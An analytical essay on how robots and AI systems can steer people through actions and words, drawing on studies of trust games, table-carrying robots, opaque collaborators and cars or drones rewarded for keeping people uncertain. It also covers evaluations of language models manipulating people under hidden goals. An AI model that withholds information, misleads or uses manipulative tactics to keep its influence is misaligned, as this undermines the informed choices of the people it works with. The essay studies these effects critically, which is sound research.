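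Duffy and Feltovich (2006) tested listeners more directly in *Words, Deeds, and Lies* by showing them both a message and the sender's last action. Overall, people did no better with both than with one. They did at least as well as with a single signal when the two agreed, but when the two conflicted in Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma, they did about as badly as people who had no information.

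In all three games, people who had just defected but now promised to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than people who had just cooperated but now announced a defection. Words therefore predicted a sender's next move better than their last action did when the two conflicted, yet listeners gave words more weight only in Stag Hunt. In the other games, they seem to have followed a rule of thumb that talk is unreliable, even though it was more informative than they thought.

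In another version, listeners could also see what the sender had promised last time, which let them catch lies. Senders became more truthful in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, listeners cooperated with 17% of senders who had broken a promise and were now making another, compared with 43% of those who had announced their last defection. This looks like a reasonable response to a liar, but across all the combinations, Duffy and Feltovich couldn't establish that listeners used the extra information, perhaps because senders now lied too seldom to make it worth using.

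### Behaving well while someone is watching

Actions had a much clearer advantage over words in a trust game. In Bracht and Feltovich (2009), *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, an investor could keep 2 points or pass them to an allocator, in which case they grew to 8. The allocator could then split the 8 points equally or keep them all. An allocator who plans to keep the points has good reason to promise a split, so a promise is weak evidence of what the allocator will do.

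Without any information, people invested 40% of the time and allocators split the money 41% of the time. One-word messages barely changed either figure. When investors could see what the allocator had done the last time someone invested, investing rose to 63% and splitting to 82%.

The rise in splitting shows that observation changed the allocators as well as the investors. Allocators knew that the next investor would see what they did, and in the last round or two, when this no longer mattered much, splitting fell to about the level in the games without observation. Many of them had been choosing their actions partly to affect someone else's beliefs, so of these economic experiments, this one is the closest to steering through action. It also resembles Gorin's case of the person who gives two months of good advice to prepare for one big lie.

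Investing also fell sharply at the end. If it hadn't, this would be a good example of exploiting people's reasoning, since trusting someone who has behaved well is usually sensible. But the investors knew how many rounds there were, and many evidently realised that a good record means less when nobody will see the next move. A person working with a robot generally isn't told when the last round is.

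These experiments probably understate the effect words can have. Bracht and Feltovich point out that in other studies, single letters and numbers sent by computer had small or mixed effects, and once made things worse, while people who could talk freely face to face cooperated considerably more. A colleague, or a robot that can speak in sentences, can give reasons for explicit advice and answer questions about it. The players here were also strangers who met briefly, so they had little chance to learn whose word they could trust.

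### Showing rather than doing

People also choose actions for their effect on others' beliefs when they want to help, for example by tying a shoelace slowly in front of a child. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it.

In the first experiment, participants moved around a grid towards one of three possible goals. Someone heading for a goal up and to the right could go right first or up first. Going right first initially looks like heading for a different goal in the lower right, so going up first makes the goal clearer. On the three trials where the route could reveal the goal in this way, participants who were showing their goal took the clearer route 1.8 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those who were just doing the task.

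The second experiment used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and participants knew which. People who were just doing the task took an efficient route to the goal. People who were showing it walked across safe colours when they could have used plain white tiles, and went back over squares they had already visited. They did this an average of 1.4 times a round, compared with 0.1 for the others. These detours didn't lose them any points.

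Ho and colleagues model showing as a choice of path for what an observer will conclude from it:

P(path | truth) ∝ P(observer infers the truth | path)^α

Here the "truth" is which goal or which colours are good, and α is how hard the demonstrator tries to pick the most informative path. The observer starts by assuming that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, and works out what would make this path sensible. The researchers compare choosing an informative path to teaching someone what even numbers are. The examples 2, 2 and 2 are correct, but 2, 18 and 202 are much better because they rule out more of the wrong ideas a learner might have.

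The demonstrators steered the observer through their actions, but this worked only because the observer considered what the path was evidence of, so it didn't bypass reasoning in the no-input sense. The evidence was also true, since the colours the demonstrators walked across were safe. The robot arm gave less accurate evidence because it exaggerated its own drift.

In a later paper, *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) gave these paths to new participants and asked them which colours were safe. People who watched someone showing had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with people who watched someone doing. Those who were told that the person was trying to communicate had about 1.14 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who weren't told.

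This result bears on bypassing in the sense of hidden influence. Most of the benefit came from the path itself, so a demonstration can teach people who haven't been told that anyone is teaching them. Some of them may have guessed, since repeatedly circling on the blue tiles looks deliberate. But telling people about the intention made the demonstration work slightly better, which suggests that its influence didn't depend on being hidden.

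Demonstrations convey fine distinctions less well. *Show or Tell?* (2020) describes a game in which teachers either typed messages to a learner or let the learner watch them play. The teacher and learner sometimes saw different things. An object's value depended on its combination of colour and shape. Only learners who received messages and shared the teacher's full view gave the right weight to the rule that pink circles were special. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to like circles of every colour.

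The mistake is reasonable, because a learner who sees only that a teacher collected three circles and scored 18 can't know that two were worth 8 and one was worth 2. Words can make that distinction, as when one teacher typed out an order of preference beginning with yellow circles. But *Show or Tell?* reports that teaching in words suffered more than demonstration when teacher and learner saw different things. A robot and its partner are often in that position, because the robot may be referring to something that only its sensors detect. A precise sentence could then work less well than a rough demonstration, unless the robot also explained what it could see.

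### What children conclude from a lesson

The same demonstration can have different effects depending on whether the watcher thinks it is a lesson. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschool children a new toy with several functions. An adult deliberately taught some children one function. For others, the adult broke off the lesson after showing that function, or seemed not to know the toy and found the function as if by accident. A last group saw no demonstration. The children who received the full lesson explored the toy less than the others and were less likely to discover its other functions.

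Bonawitz and colleagues think the children were drawing a rational conclusion, not losing their curiosity because they were taught. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show them everything interesting about it, so if she shows them only one thing, there probably isn't much else to find. An adult who finds the function by accident gives them no such evidence, and neither does a teacher who has to stop halfway.

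In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching an adult teach another adult. The researchers' explanation is that another child probably knows about as much as you do, so a lesson for that child is a good guide to what you need to know. A lesson for an adult may leave out things adults already know. The effect of the pupil's age is hard to explain if children merely lose interest after seeing any lesson.

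Here too, learners can use evidence well without being independent. The children who saw the accidental discovery were more independent and found out more about the toy. The children who had been taught sensibly concluded from the teacher's silence that the toy had no other functions, but they were wrong because she had left some out. Someone who wanted to keep children away from those functions could rely on this inference without lying. The person in Keeling's example has the same weakness, reasoning perfectly from half the evidence, but here the learner also treats the silence as evidence.

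A robot that stops, waits for its partner to look, and slowly turns the table clockwise may have the same effect. The partner learns more easily what to do, but may also assume that there is no other good way to turn the table and nothing else to watch for, such as a step. A partner who happens to see the robot turn a table has less reason to assume this. The result comes from preschoolers with a toy and may not extend to adults moving furniture, though adults presumably also expect a teacher to mention what matters.

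Teaching doesn't always narrow what children try. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, preschoolers played with a toy that had four functions. They tried and discovered fewer things only when instruction was combined with a demonstration of one function. Children who received instruction without a demonstration spent plenty of time on the function the adult cared about and still explored the rest. This fits the idea that children learn from what a teacher leaves out of a demonstration, which they can't do before the teacher has demonstrated anything.

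The review *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* suggests that direct verbal teaching may by default produce the most faithful copying and the least experimenting of any teaching method, including demonstration. But teachers can change this through their choice of words. Children are more likely to copy pointless steps when an adult says "this is how we do it" than "this is how she always does it". A robot turning a table with a partner might similarly leave the partner freer to try another way if it said "this is one way to turn it" rather than "this is how we turn tables".

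## Experiments with robots: commands, explanations and silent moves

In the economists' games, a single letter of advice influenced people more often than an equally informative action did. Roboticists have found a similar result in experiments with a robot and a table, but their comparison is less clean because the robots that talked also moved.

### What it took to turn the table

Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 200 people online, paid them 50 cents each and asked which way they would prefer to carry the slightly tilted table out of the room. They excluded anyone who already preferred the robot's way, failed an attention check or had missing data. This left 151 people, all of whom initially disagreed with the robot.

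Each person did the task twice with one of three robots. Every robot estimated how willing the person was to switch to its way of doing the task, and gave way if the person seemed unlikely to switch. One robot could only turn the table, the second could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", and the third could give commands. The researchers later tested two more sentences, each on 52 people.

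| What the robot could say | People who switched | Did the words give the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | No words |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% | No |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% | No |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 94% | Yes |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% | No |

The commands gave no reason but worked best, and chance is unlikely to explain why they did better than silence or "I think I know the best way". The difference between 60% and 79% was not statistically significant.

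The talking robots also used silent moves, so the experiment did not compare moving with talk alone. In the sample runs the researchers describe, the robot spoke only after the person had resisted its turn. Some people assigned to the robot with commands never heard one, because they switched after the first silent disagreement. The commands therefore got people to switch after silent moves had failed.

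An earlier round of data collection gives a more direct comparison. Whenever someone tried to turn the table the worse way, the table didn't move. Some people then saw an on-screen message that the robot had tried to turn it the other way, while others saw the robot ask them to switch. Most people switched immediately when the robot asked. But even the "silent" version included a written message, and nobody felt a tug on a real table, so a physical robot might do better or worse.

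People could resist the silent robot's moves, since 40% of them didn't switch. They still had to decide which button to click, so the moves didn't bypass reasoning in the no-input sense. The moves weren't hidden either, because everyone could see that the robot was pulling the other way, even if they couldn't see why. But resistance was easy, because the planner gave way to people who persisted. Some of the 40% might have switched if the robot had held on longer.

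It is harder to tell what the other 60% were thinking, because the researchers discuss written comments only from people who had heard the robot speak. The 60% may have guessed that the robot had a good reason, or they may have wanted to finish and collect their 50 cents.

Those comments suggest that people who followed commands often supplied a reason themselves. Besides the participant who guessed that the robot wanted to see the doorway, one thought that "it was easier for me to move than for him". Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that people assumed there must be a reason for the request. If so, they were treating the command as evidence, much as Levy thinks people treat a default. But people wrote these comments after the task, and someone who has obeyed an order may well come up with a reason afterwards.

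Obeying the robot also made little difference to participants, since the table left the room either way. Their willingness to click the other button doesn't show that they would walk backwards down a step because a robot told them to.

People may even have followed the robot when it was wrong. While setting up the planner, the researchers had people do the task twice. In the second round, the robot began by saying "I think I know the best way of doing the task", then aimed for whichever position the pair had not ended up in before. Most people became very willing to switch. But for anyone who had finished the first round with the robot facing the door, the robot's "best way" was the worse one. No comparison group did the second round without hearing the sentence, so some of the change may have come from practice.

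### The sentence about the camera

In their 2017 preprint, Nikolaidis and colleagues only suggested that the robot might mention its camera. They had tried this by the time they published the paper in 2018, so their study is one of the few that bear directly on whether giving a true reason works better than making a silent move.

With the sentence about the camera, 94% of people switched, significantly more than the 79% who switched for "I think I know the best way". About 3 out of 52 people held out, compared with 11 out of 53. One participant wrote that they had wanted to go the other way until they found out about the camera, so the reason seems to have changed their mind. The vaguer claims instead drew comments such as "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it" and "maybe he was programmed to oppose me".

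It is less clear how much the reason added. The researchers compared the sentence about the camera only with "I think I know the best way", which is hesitant and gives no reason. A fairer comparison is with "I know the best way", which also gives no reason but sounds confident. That sentence got 90%, compared with 94% for the one about the camera, a difference of about two people in groups of 52. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from the robot sounding more confident. But removing "I think" didn't make a statistically significant difference either, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from confidence and how much from mentioning the camera.

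The results also don't show that commands work better than reasons. Nobody held out against the robot that gave commands, and about three people held out against the one that gave an explanation. If the two were equally effective, all three holdouts would end up in the explanation group by chance about one time in eight. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to hear either a command or the true reason, because the later groups took part after the original experiment. Nikolaidis and colleagues recommend commands as the most effective way for a robot to communicate its goal. Their results support choosing commands over vague claims to know best, but not over an honest explanation.

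The gap between the explanation and the silent robot is much larger (94% versus 60%). But the explanation added both words and a reason, and the confident sentence without a reason did nearly as well. People's comments are better evidence than these percentages that the reason mattered.

People rated their agreement that "the robot is trustworthy" on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings of the silent robot and the one that gave commands were close enough for the researchers to call them equivalent, using a margin of half a point. The researchers couldn't show the same for the robot that said "I think I know the best way", and concluded that it had lost people's trust. But failing to show that two ratings are close doesn't show that they differ. Trust seemed to rise with the explanation about the camera, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

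Nikolaidis and colleagues think the vague sentences did worse partly because people couldn't check them. They cite a driving experiment in which messages such as "the car is braking" led to poor driving, while ones such as "there is an obstacle ahead" improved it. A driver can see the obstacle, but someone told that the robot knows best has nothing to look for, which may also make the remark sound rude.

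They also suggest that people may have doubted the vague claims because nothing marked the robot as an authority. In another experiment they cite, people followed a robot labelled as an emergency guide during a simulated fire alarm, including some who had just watched it navigate badly. A similar label might have persuaded more people that the table robot knew best, without giving them any information about doors or cameras.

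### Robots that don't reveal what they can do

A robot can sometimes help its partner more by not showing what it can do. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) studied robots that share a goal with a person who doesn't know the robot's abilities. In their main example, the robot and the person build a tower from tall and short blocks. A "capable" robot can pick up any block, while a "confused" one can pick up only the short ones.

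The researchers call a robot opaque if its partner ends up with the same belief about it whichever kind it is. If *b* is the person's final estimate of the probability that the robot is capable, then

*b* after working with a capable robot = *b* after working with a confused robot

The simplest way to achieve this is for both kinds of robot to behave identically. A transparent robot instead gets extra reward for actions that reveal which kind it is.

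The scoring in the tower task shows why it might be worth withholding this information. In each round, the person added a block and the robot put another on top. The pair gained 0.5 points if the two blocks matched and lost 0.5 if they didn't, and every tall block earned an extra 0.1. Suppose the person starts with short blocks to be safe. The following figures are a simplified calculation, not the researchers' own, and they ignore the blocks' colours:

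| Rounds | Capable robot always uses short blocks | Capable robot uses a tall block, and the person then switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Revealing the robot's ability causes a mismatch at the start, and the pair needs six rounds to make up for it. The towers in the experiment had only six blocks, which is three rounds. In the researchers' simulations, too, opaque robots do better when the interaction is short or the person learns slowly, while transparent ones do better when there is enough time for the pair to benefit from what the person learns.

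Thirteen people each built eight towers with a real robot arm. After working with an opaque robot, they correctly said which kind it was 48% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. With a transparent robot, they were right 75% of the time. But they scored higher with the opaque robots and liked both about equally. The researchers also ran an online study in which 30 people shared control of a simulated car with a robot for three moves at a time. Scores were again higher overall with the opaque robot, and people had no clear preference.

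This doesn't show that people are happy for a robot to withhold information from them. Nobody told them which algorithm they were working with, and people who don't know that a robot is withholding information can hardly rate it lower for doing so. Telling them afterwards what the robot had withheld and asking again would be more informative. The case fits the hidden sense of bypassing fairly well, since people couldn't easily have discovered what the robot was leaving out. But it differs importantly from Keeling's example of withheld evidence, because the robot and the person had the same goal and the person did better as a result.

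People may also have done well because they could predict what the opaque robot would do next, which has little to do with ignorance. It would choose the same block whichever kind of robot it was, and Sagheb and colleagues suggest that this made it easier to coordinate with. In that respect it was easier to understand, even though people learned less about what it could do.

Neither robot could talk. A capable robot that said "I can lift the tall ones" before the first round would have avoided the mismatch and let the pair use tall blocks throughout. So the experiments show that revealing something by moving can hurt the pair's performance, but they don't show that a robot's partner is better off uninformed. They also give a robot that will work with the same person for months some reason to be transparent, since an early loss matters less when the person has plenty of time to use what they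 learned.

### Drivers who stop giving way

People who work with the same partner for a long time also have a chance to notice what it is doing. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a car could keep slowing the same driver down. The car again earned reward for slowing the driver without a collision, for example by pulling out in front, while the driver earned points for making progress safely.

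Ten people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose what to do from a menu. Everyone met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. People often gave way to the car at first, but by the end the online participants were passing it more often and the people in the simulator were getting further along the road. At the online roundabout, people rarely gave way even at the beginning. The people in the simulator had practised until they reached expert-level scores, so they probably hadn't just become better at driving in it.

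At the very least, people changed their behaviour in response to what happened. The car lost reward for collisions as well, so someone who kept going could learn that it was less dangerous than it looked. A driver who concludes that the car always backs off in the end has learned something true from the evidence, and that counts as reasoning even if they never put it into words.

But drivers could also have come to give way less often without reasoning about the car. They might have repeated whatever had earned them points, or got used to a car pulling out and stopped flinching. Researchers could test this by announcing halfway through that the car was now controlled by a new program that made no effort to avoid crashes. Drivers who had been reasoning about the car should start giving way again at once, while those who had only formed a habit would probably need a scare or two first.

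Whichever explanation is right, the influence was strongest on people who hadn't yet got used to the car. This counts in favour of silent steering, because people can sometimes free themselves from it through practice alone, but it is a problem for a designer who wants the steering to last.

### Keeping people guessing

The designer's solution in the 2022 study was to make the robot harder to read. Sagheb and colleagues added a bonus to the robot's reward for leaving the person uncertain:

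new reward = original reward + λ*H*(*b*)

Here *b* is the person's belief about how the robot will coordinate with them, such as whether it is really trying to avoid a collision. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If someone thinks there is an even chance that the robot will back off, the entropy is 1 bit, and if they are 90% sure, it is about 0.47 bits. The number λ sets how much of its original reward the robot will give up to keep the person uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that robots may "mislead humans" in order to maintain their influence.

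To test the idea, they had eleven people walk back and forth across a room to collect blocks while a drone flew across their path. One version of the drone always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. The other switched between a shorter distance and a longer one, so that people couldn't tell how close they could get. Everyone crossed paths with each version 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent less time backing away, because people let it go first more often.

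The researchers suggest that people had learned when the predictable drone would yield. This is plausible, but the predictable drone's time in reverse didn't rise significantly between the early and late crossings. People may also have waited because they were nervous, since a drone that sometimes flies closer before retreating is more alarming. If the researchers' explanation is right, though, the method depends on people's ability to reason, because someone who never learned from the drone's behaviour wouldn't be any worse off when it became erratic. In that case, the robot leaves people who reason well with too little information, but it doesn't bypass their reasoning in the no-input sense.

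All these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and none of them asked people whether they had noticed being influenced. In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues asked about something close to this. Twenty people drove alongside three versions of a car, meeting each one 60 times. One version used the standard planner, another added random variations to its movements, and the third used the researchers' new framework, which plans for how the driver will adapt. All three slowed people down at first, but only the third was still doing so after 30 encounters in each setting, so random variation alone was not enough to maintain the car's influence.

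After each version, the drivers rated how predictable the car had been and how much they had changed their inputs because of what it did. They found the third car the hardest to predict and said they had changed their behaviour the most with it. Their answers agreed with the measurements, so they could tell which car affected them most.

Any driver will react when a car pulls out in front, and will say so if asked. But the drivers didn't have to say whether they thought the car was trying to slow them down, so they could have noticed the effect without noticing the purpose, like the person who sees that the table is tilted but doesn't know that the robot tilted it deliberately. The car they were most aware of reacting to was also the one they were least able to get past. Being aware of an influence probably doesn't help much if you can't predict what will happen next.

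Like drivers, researchers find such influence difficult to identify. *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) attributes the researchers' difficulty to the complexity of the interactions.

### An algorithm that threatens and keeps its word

Software can also steer people over many rounds of a game by rewarding and punishing what they do. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) started with an algorithm that had done better than 24 others in a large comparison. The algorithm works out a set of strategies in advance. It then sets aside any that seem unlikely to meet its target for average winnings, follows one of the rest for a few rounds, and adjusts the target according to how well it did.

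Several of the strategies pair a compromise with a punishment for departing from it. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, which describes using the same algorithm to control a robot, gives examples from a game about sharing blocks. The algorithm might insist on always getting the best blocks, propose taking turns, or let its partner have them. Without words, it can only convey such an offer through its moves, by rewarding some of its partner's choices and not others.

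In an early study, people and the algorithm reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, although people playing each other also failed to cooperate consistently. Crandall and colleagues then let the algorithm send and respond to ready-made messages. The messages cost nothing to send and didn't commit anyone to anything, which economists call cheap talk.

In the last of three further studies, 66 people played three games through a computer that hid whether their partner was a person or the algorithm. Messages doubled the proportion of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people were paired with each other or with the algorithm.

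Two copies of the algorithm cooperated about as often without messages as people did with them. The moves evidently contained enough information for a partner that was good at reading them. A person who suddenly gets a low score may not know whether their partner is punishing them for the last round, has become greedy or is trying something out. A message like "Let's cooperate" removes much of that doubt. The words seem to have helped people here work out what the moves were for.

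Some of the messages were less helpful to reasoning than that. The algorithm sent significantly more threats and hateful messages than people did, while people sent more praise. A threat to punish someone gives them a reason to cooperate if the punishment is real, just as Irving's threat to end a friendship gives Tonya a reason to go along with him. An insult gives them no reason, and if it works, it bypasses reasoning in the non-rational sense. Crandall and colleagues report how often each player sent each kind of message, but those frequencies don't show which kinds produced the cooperation. Participants rated the algorithm's messages as useful as a human partner's, and many couldn't tell they were playing a machine.

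The messages also went both ways. The algorithm used its partner's proposals to help choose a strategy, which may be one reason it cooperated more. It can't be the only reason, since an earlier version that sent messages but ignored replies still earned more with people in a block-sharing game.

The messages probably also worked because the algorithm usually did what it said. It based its promises on what it planned to do, whereas a sizeable share of the human players broke some of theirs. Someone who plays the same partner repeatedly can check its words against its actions, so it is sensible to listen to a partner that has been honest so far. In Duffy and Feltovich's games, by contrast, people met a new partner every round, and messages did little to increase cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

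### Today's manipulation tests cover words

AI companies and academics now test whether language models manipulate people, using much larger experiments than any of these robot studies. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind project, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, finance or health question with the model Gemini 3 Pro, or read a set of cards that favoured one side. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

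The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how far people changed their beliefs and behaviour, including whether they would commit money. Given the right instructions, the model did manipulate people and change what they believed and did. But the number of manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how much effect a conversation had. Counting a robot's suspicious moves may be a similarly unreliable way to predict its effect on people.

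The tests were entirely in text. Akbulut and colleagues use "AI" to mean language models, and they treat nudging as separate from manipulation because it works by changing the choice architecture. That division is reasonable for a chatbot, which mostly has only words to work with, but less suitable for an agent that fills in forms and arranges calendars. Such an agent could influence someone by choosing which appointment to offer first, and a test of what it says would miss this.

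*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies, including false urgency and emotional blackmail. The tests use only conversation, with another language model playing the user. Simulating the user makes it possible to run 13,000 dialogues, but when a simulated user gives in, that is weak evidence of how a person would react, and even weaker evidence about influences that work through habit or effort.

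Some experts have noticed part of this gap. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 specialists discussed software agents that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. It counts manipulation among the ways such agents can go wrong, and points out that tests designed for chatbots miss forms of misuse that become possible when an agent uses tools over many steps. It focuses mainly on security and privacy, though, and doesn't propose a test for steering through action.

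Adapting the DeepMind design for this purpose wouldn't be hard. Each person could plan a week's work with an agent that shares their calendar, and the researchers could give some of the agents a hidden preference for one of the person's projects. Each agent could move, order and pre-fill tasks, but not argue for them. The researchers could then ask what the person had noticed, reveal any hidden preference, and let them plan the week again.

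## Experiments on learning that happens without reasoning

In the experiments with robots, people had to choose a button or decide when to brake, so their reasoning could always have contributed. But practice can also change how people move without their deciding anything. Psychologists call this implicit learning, as opposed to explicit learning, such as working out that you need to aim further to the right. Experiments on implicit learning are the best evidence that steering through action can bypass reasoning in the no-input sense.

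### Knowing the trick and still missing

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, had 18 people turn their wrist to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, spaced 45° apart in a ring. After some normal practice, the researchers rotated the cursor's path 45° anticlockwise from where the hand was pointing. One group made two movements with the rotation and missed by about 45° each time. The researchers then told them about the rotation and explained that they could counter it by aiming at the next target clockwise.

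This worked immediately, and people's errors fell to nearly zero. But as they went on, the cursor drifted clockwise, away from the target they were trying to hit and towards the one they were aiming at. Mazzoni and Krakauer think this happened because the nervous system predicts where a movement will take the cursor. When people aimed at one target and saw the cursor arrive at another, their nervous systems treated the mismatch as an error and gradually corrected it, even though the strategy depended on that mismatch.

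To find out how much people's movements had changed, the researchers asked them to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target, with the rotation still on. Someone who had learned nothing would have missed by 45°, but the participants missed by 19° on average. The researchers then turned the rotation off and told the participants so. Their hands still went too far clockwise, by about 14° on average.

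When people aimed at the neighbouring target with no rotation, they could go back to normal within one movement, so they weren't simply having trouble giving up a strategy. Knowing about the rotation also didn't slow the implicit learning at first. A second group, which had heard no explanation, learned at about the same rate over the first 24 movements. In interviews afterwards, everyone in the first group said they had been frustrated at getting worse, and nobody knew why it had happened.

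They used reasoning to decide to reach and to choose where to aim, but it contributed nothing to the drift, which went against what they knew and what they were trying to do. It would be hard to call this exploiting their reasoning, because they still drifted after reasoning correctly about the rotation.

### A cursor that people knew to ignore

These people were still trying to control the cursor, so the drift might have been a clumsy attempt to do that. Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, ruled this out by making the cursor irrelevant. Participants couldn't see their hands. The researchers told them that the cursor would follow a fixed path whichever way they moved, and reminded them during the task to ignore it and reach straight for the target.

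The researchers gave each of eight groups of 12 people a different cursor path, from one that went straight to the target to one that missed it by 45°. In every group whose cursor missed, people's hands drifted in the direction opposite the miss. Another 30 people did a longer version with 1,280 reaches. By the end, their hands were about 25° off, whether the cursor missed by 1.75°, 3.5° or 15°. At 1.75°, much of the cursor still overlapped the target.

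People in experiments of this kind know about the misleading cursor, but according to *Motor biases reflect a misalignment between visual and proprioceptive reference frames* (2026), they don't notice that their movements have changed. Telling them about the cursor and asking them to resist its influence didn't stop their movements from changing.

### How much of the learning is deliberate?

Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, separated the two kinds of learning by asking people where they were aiming. They put a ring of numbers around the target, and before each reach people said which number they would aim at. The researchers then calculated

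implicit learning = actual direction of the hand − stated direction of aim

Participants were not told about the 45° rotation of the cursor's path. They tried widely different aims at first and then made smaller adjustments, while the unintended part of their movement grew slowly and steadily. After 320 reaches, the unintended part was about 34° for people who could watch the cursor throughout each movement and 26° for those who saw only its final position. Deliberate aiming made up most of the remaining correction.

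Deliberate aiming can also correct drift. Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, gave people more practice with a strategy like Mazzoni and Krakauer's. After about 100 reaches their errors began to shrink, and eventually they were hitting the target again. They probably saw they were missing and changed their aim. Implicit learning continued in the meantime, so they regained control of where the cursor went without gaining control of the process that had been pushing it off course.

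Researchers disagree about how to measure the two parts. In *Measures of Implicit and Explicit Adaptation Do Not Linearly Add*, 't Hart, Taqvi and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption behind the subtraction in several ways and found that it failed. The 2014 results had already hinted at this. When Taylor and colleagues removed the cursor and asked people to reach straight for the target, the remaining error was about 5° smaller than the subtraction implied, and the two measures agreed only weakly from person to person. The figures of 34° and 26° are therefore rough. This problem doesn't affect the experiments with the irrelevant cursor, because people in them had no reason to aim anywhere but at the target.

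The review *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that textbooks have overstated how much motor learning is implicit. The textbook view draws heavily on the case of H.M., a patient with severe amnesia who got better at drawing in a mirror over several sessions without remembering that he had done it before. Tsay and colleagues point out that he could have used deliberate strategies within each session. In mirror-reversal tasks where researchers ask people where they are aiming, deliberate strategies account for over 90% of the learning.

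Implicit learning also seems to be limited. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) had people practise for five consecutive days to see whether implicit learning would gradually replace deliberate aiming, but the implicit learning levelled off.

### Unnoticed, but not unreasoned

*Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that people didn't notice in themselves but that apparently didn't bypass their reasoning. The researchers didn't show people the cursor until 1.5 seconds after each reach, a delay that almost eliminates automatic correction. They also increased the rotation half a degree at a time to 70°, and later reduced it to 25°.

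The researchers occasionally removed the cursor and asked people to reach straight for the target, but their hands were still 10° to 14° off. Yet the same people had earlier faced a sudden 70° rotation, which the researchers had explained to them, and had then been able to drop their correction almost completely.

Wang and colleagues suspected that when people didn't notice the rotation growing, they blamed part of the error on their own movements and kept correcting for it. To test this, they exposed two new groups to the same rotation. They told one group exactly how the rotation would grow, and told the other only that people's movements tend to become biased when they can't see their hand. Compared with the original experiment, the leftover error was about 6° smaller in the group that knew about the rotation and 9° larger in the group that expected a bias of their own.

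People's correction depended on what they believed had caused the error, so their reasoning had some input even though they didn't notice the correction. This kind of learning bypasses reasoning at most in the hidden sense.

A robot could also use this to mislead people with words. Suppose it gradually pulls harder on one side of a table and tells its partner "people often start favouring one arm when they're tired". The statement may be true, but it could lead the partner to think their own arm is causing the pull and to keep correcting for it after the robot has stopped. Saying "I'm pulling to the left" would probably reduce the problem but might not remove it, since even the people who knew about the rotation had some error left over.

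### Could the drift be reasoning that misfires?

Levy holds that even an unconscious process can be reasoning if its function is to give reasons their due weight. On this view, the drift may not bypass reasoning. People need some way to keep their movements accurate as muscles tire and conditions change, and a cursor that lands to the left of where you aimed is usually good evidence that your arm has gone wrong. Perhaps the drift is reasoning that goes wrong in a laboratory, just as Levy thinks voters' reasoning goes wrong when they treat the order of a ballot as advice.

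The results with the irrelevant cursor make this hard to accept. In the shorter experiment, people's early corrections grew with the size of the error up to about 4.4° and then leveled off. In the longer one, an error of 1.75° eventually produced as much drift as one of 15°. The process was also unaffected by the best evidence people had, the researchers' statement that the cursor had nothing to do with their hand. In a mechanism that responds this way, reasons don't have the weight they should. Someone could still call it reasoning because of what it normally does for people, but they would then have to call many other bodily processes reasoning too, perhaps including the way pupils adjust to light.

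The philosophy paper *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* makes a more natural distinction between the strategies people use in these tasks, which it describes as practical reasoning that leads to conscious intentions, and the implicit drift. By that standard, a single reach for a target involves both reasoning and adaptation without reasoning. The correction that Wang and colleagues found falls in between, because it is unintended but changes with what people believe.

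### A robot with its hands on the table

A robot that pushes, resists or guides someone's hand can produce the mismatches that cause implicit learning. Most of these experiments used a misleading cursor instead of a push. In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation* (2025), which is closer to the case of a robot, people pressed on a handle that didn't move, as they might when a robot holds the other end of a table still. The force they applied moved a cursor, and the researchers told them about its misleading path. The findings suggest that the commands people send to their muscles contribute to implicit learning, so their hands may not have to move for it to occur.

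The review *What can ANS signals tell us about motor learning?* (2025) says that when a machine pushes people's arms, deliberate changes of aim also account for a sizeable part of how they learn to compensate, so the learning isn't purely implicit.

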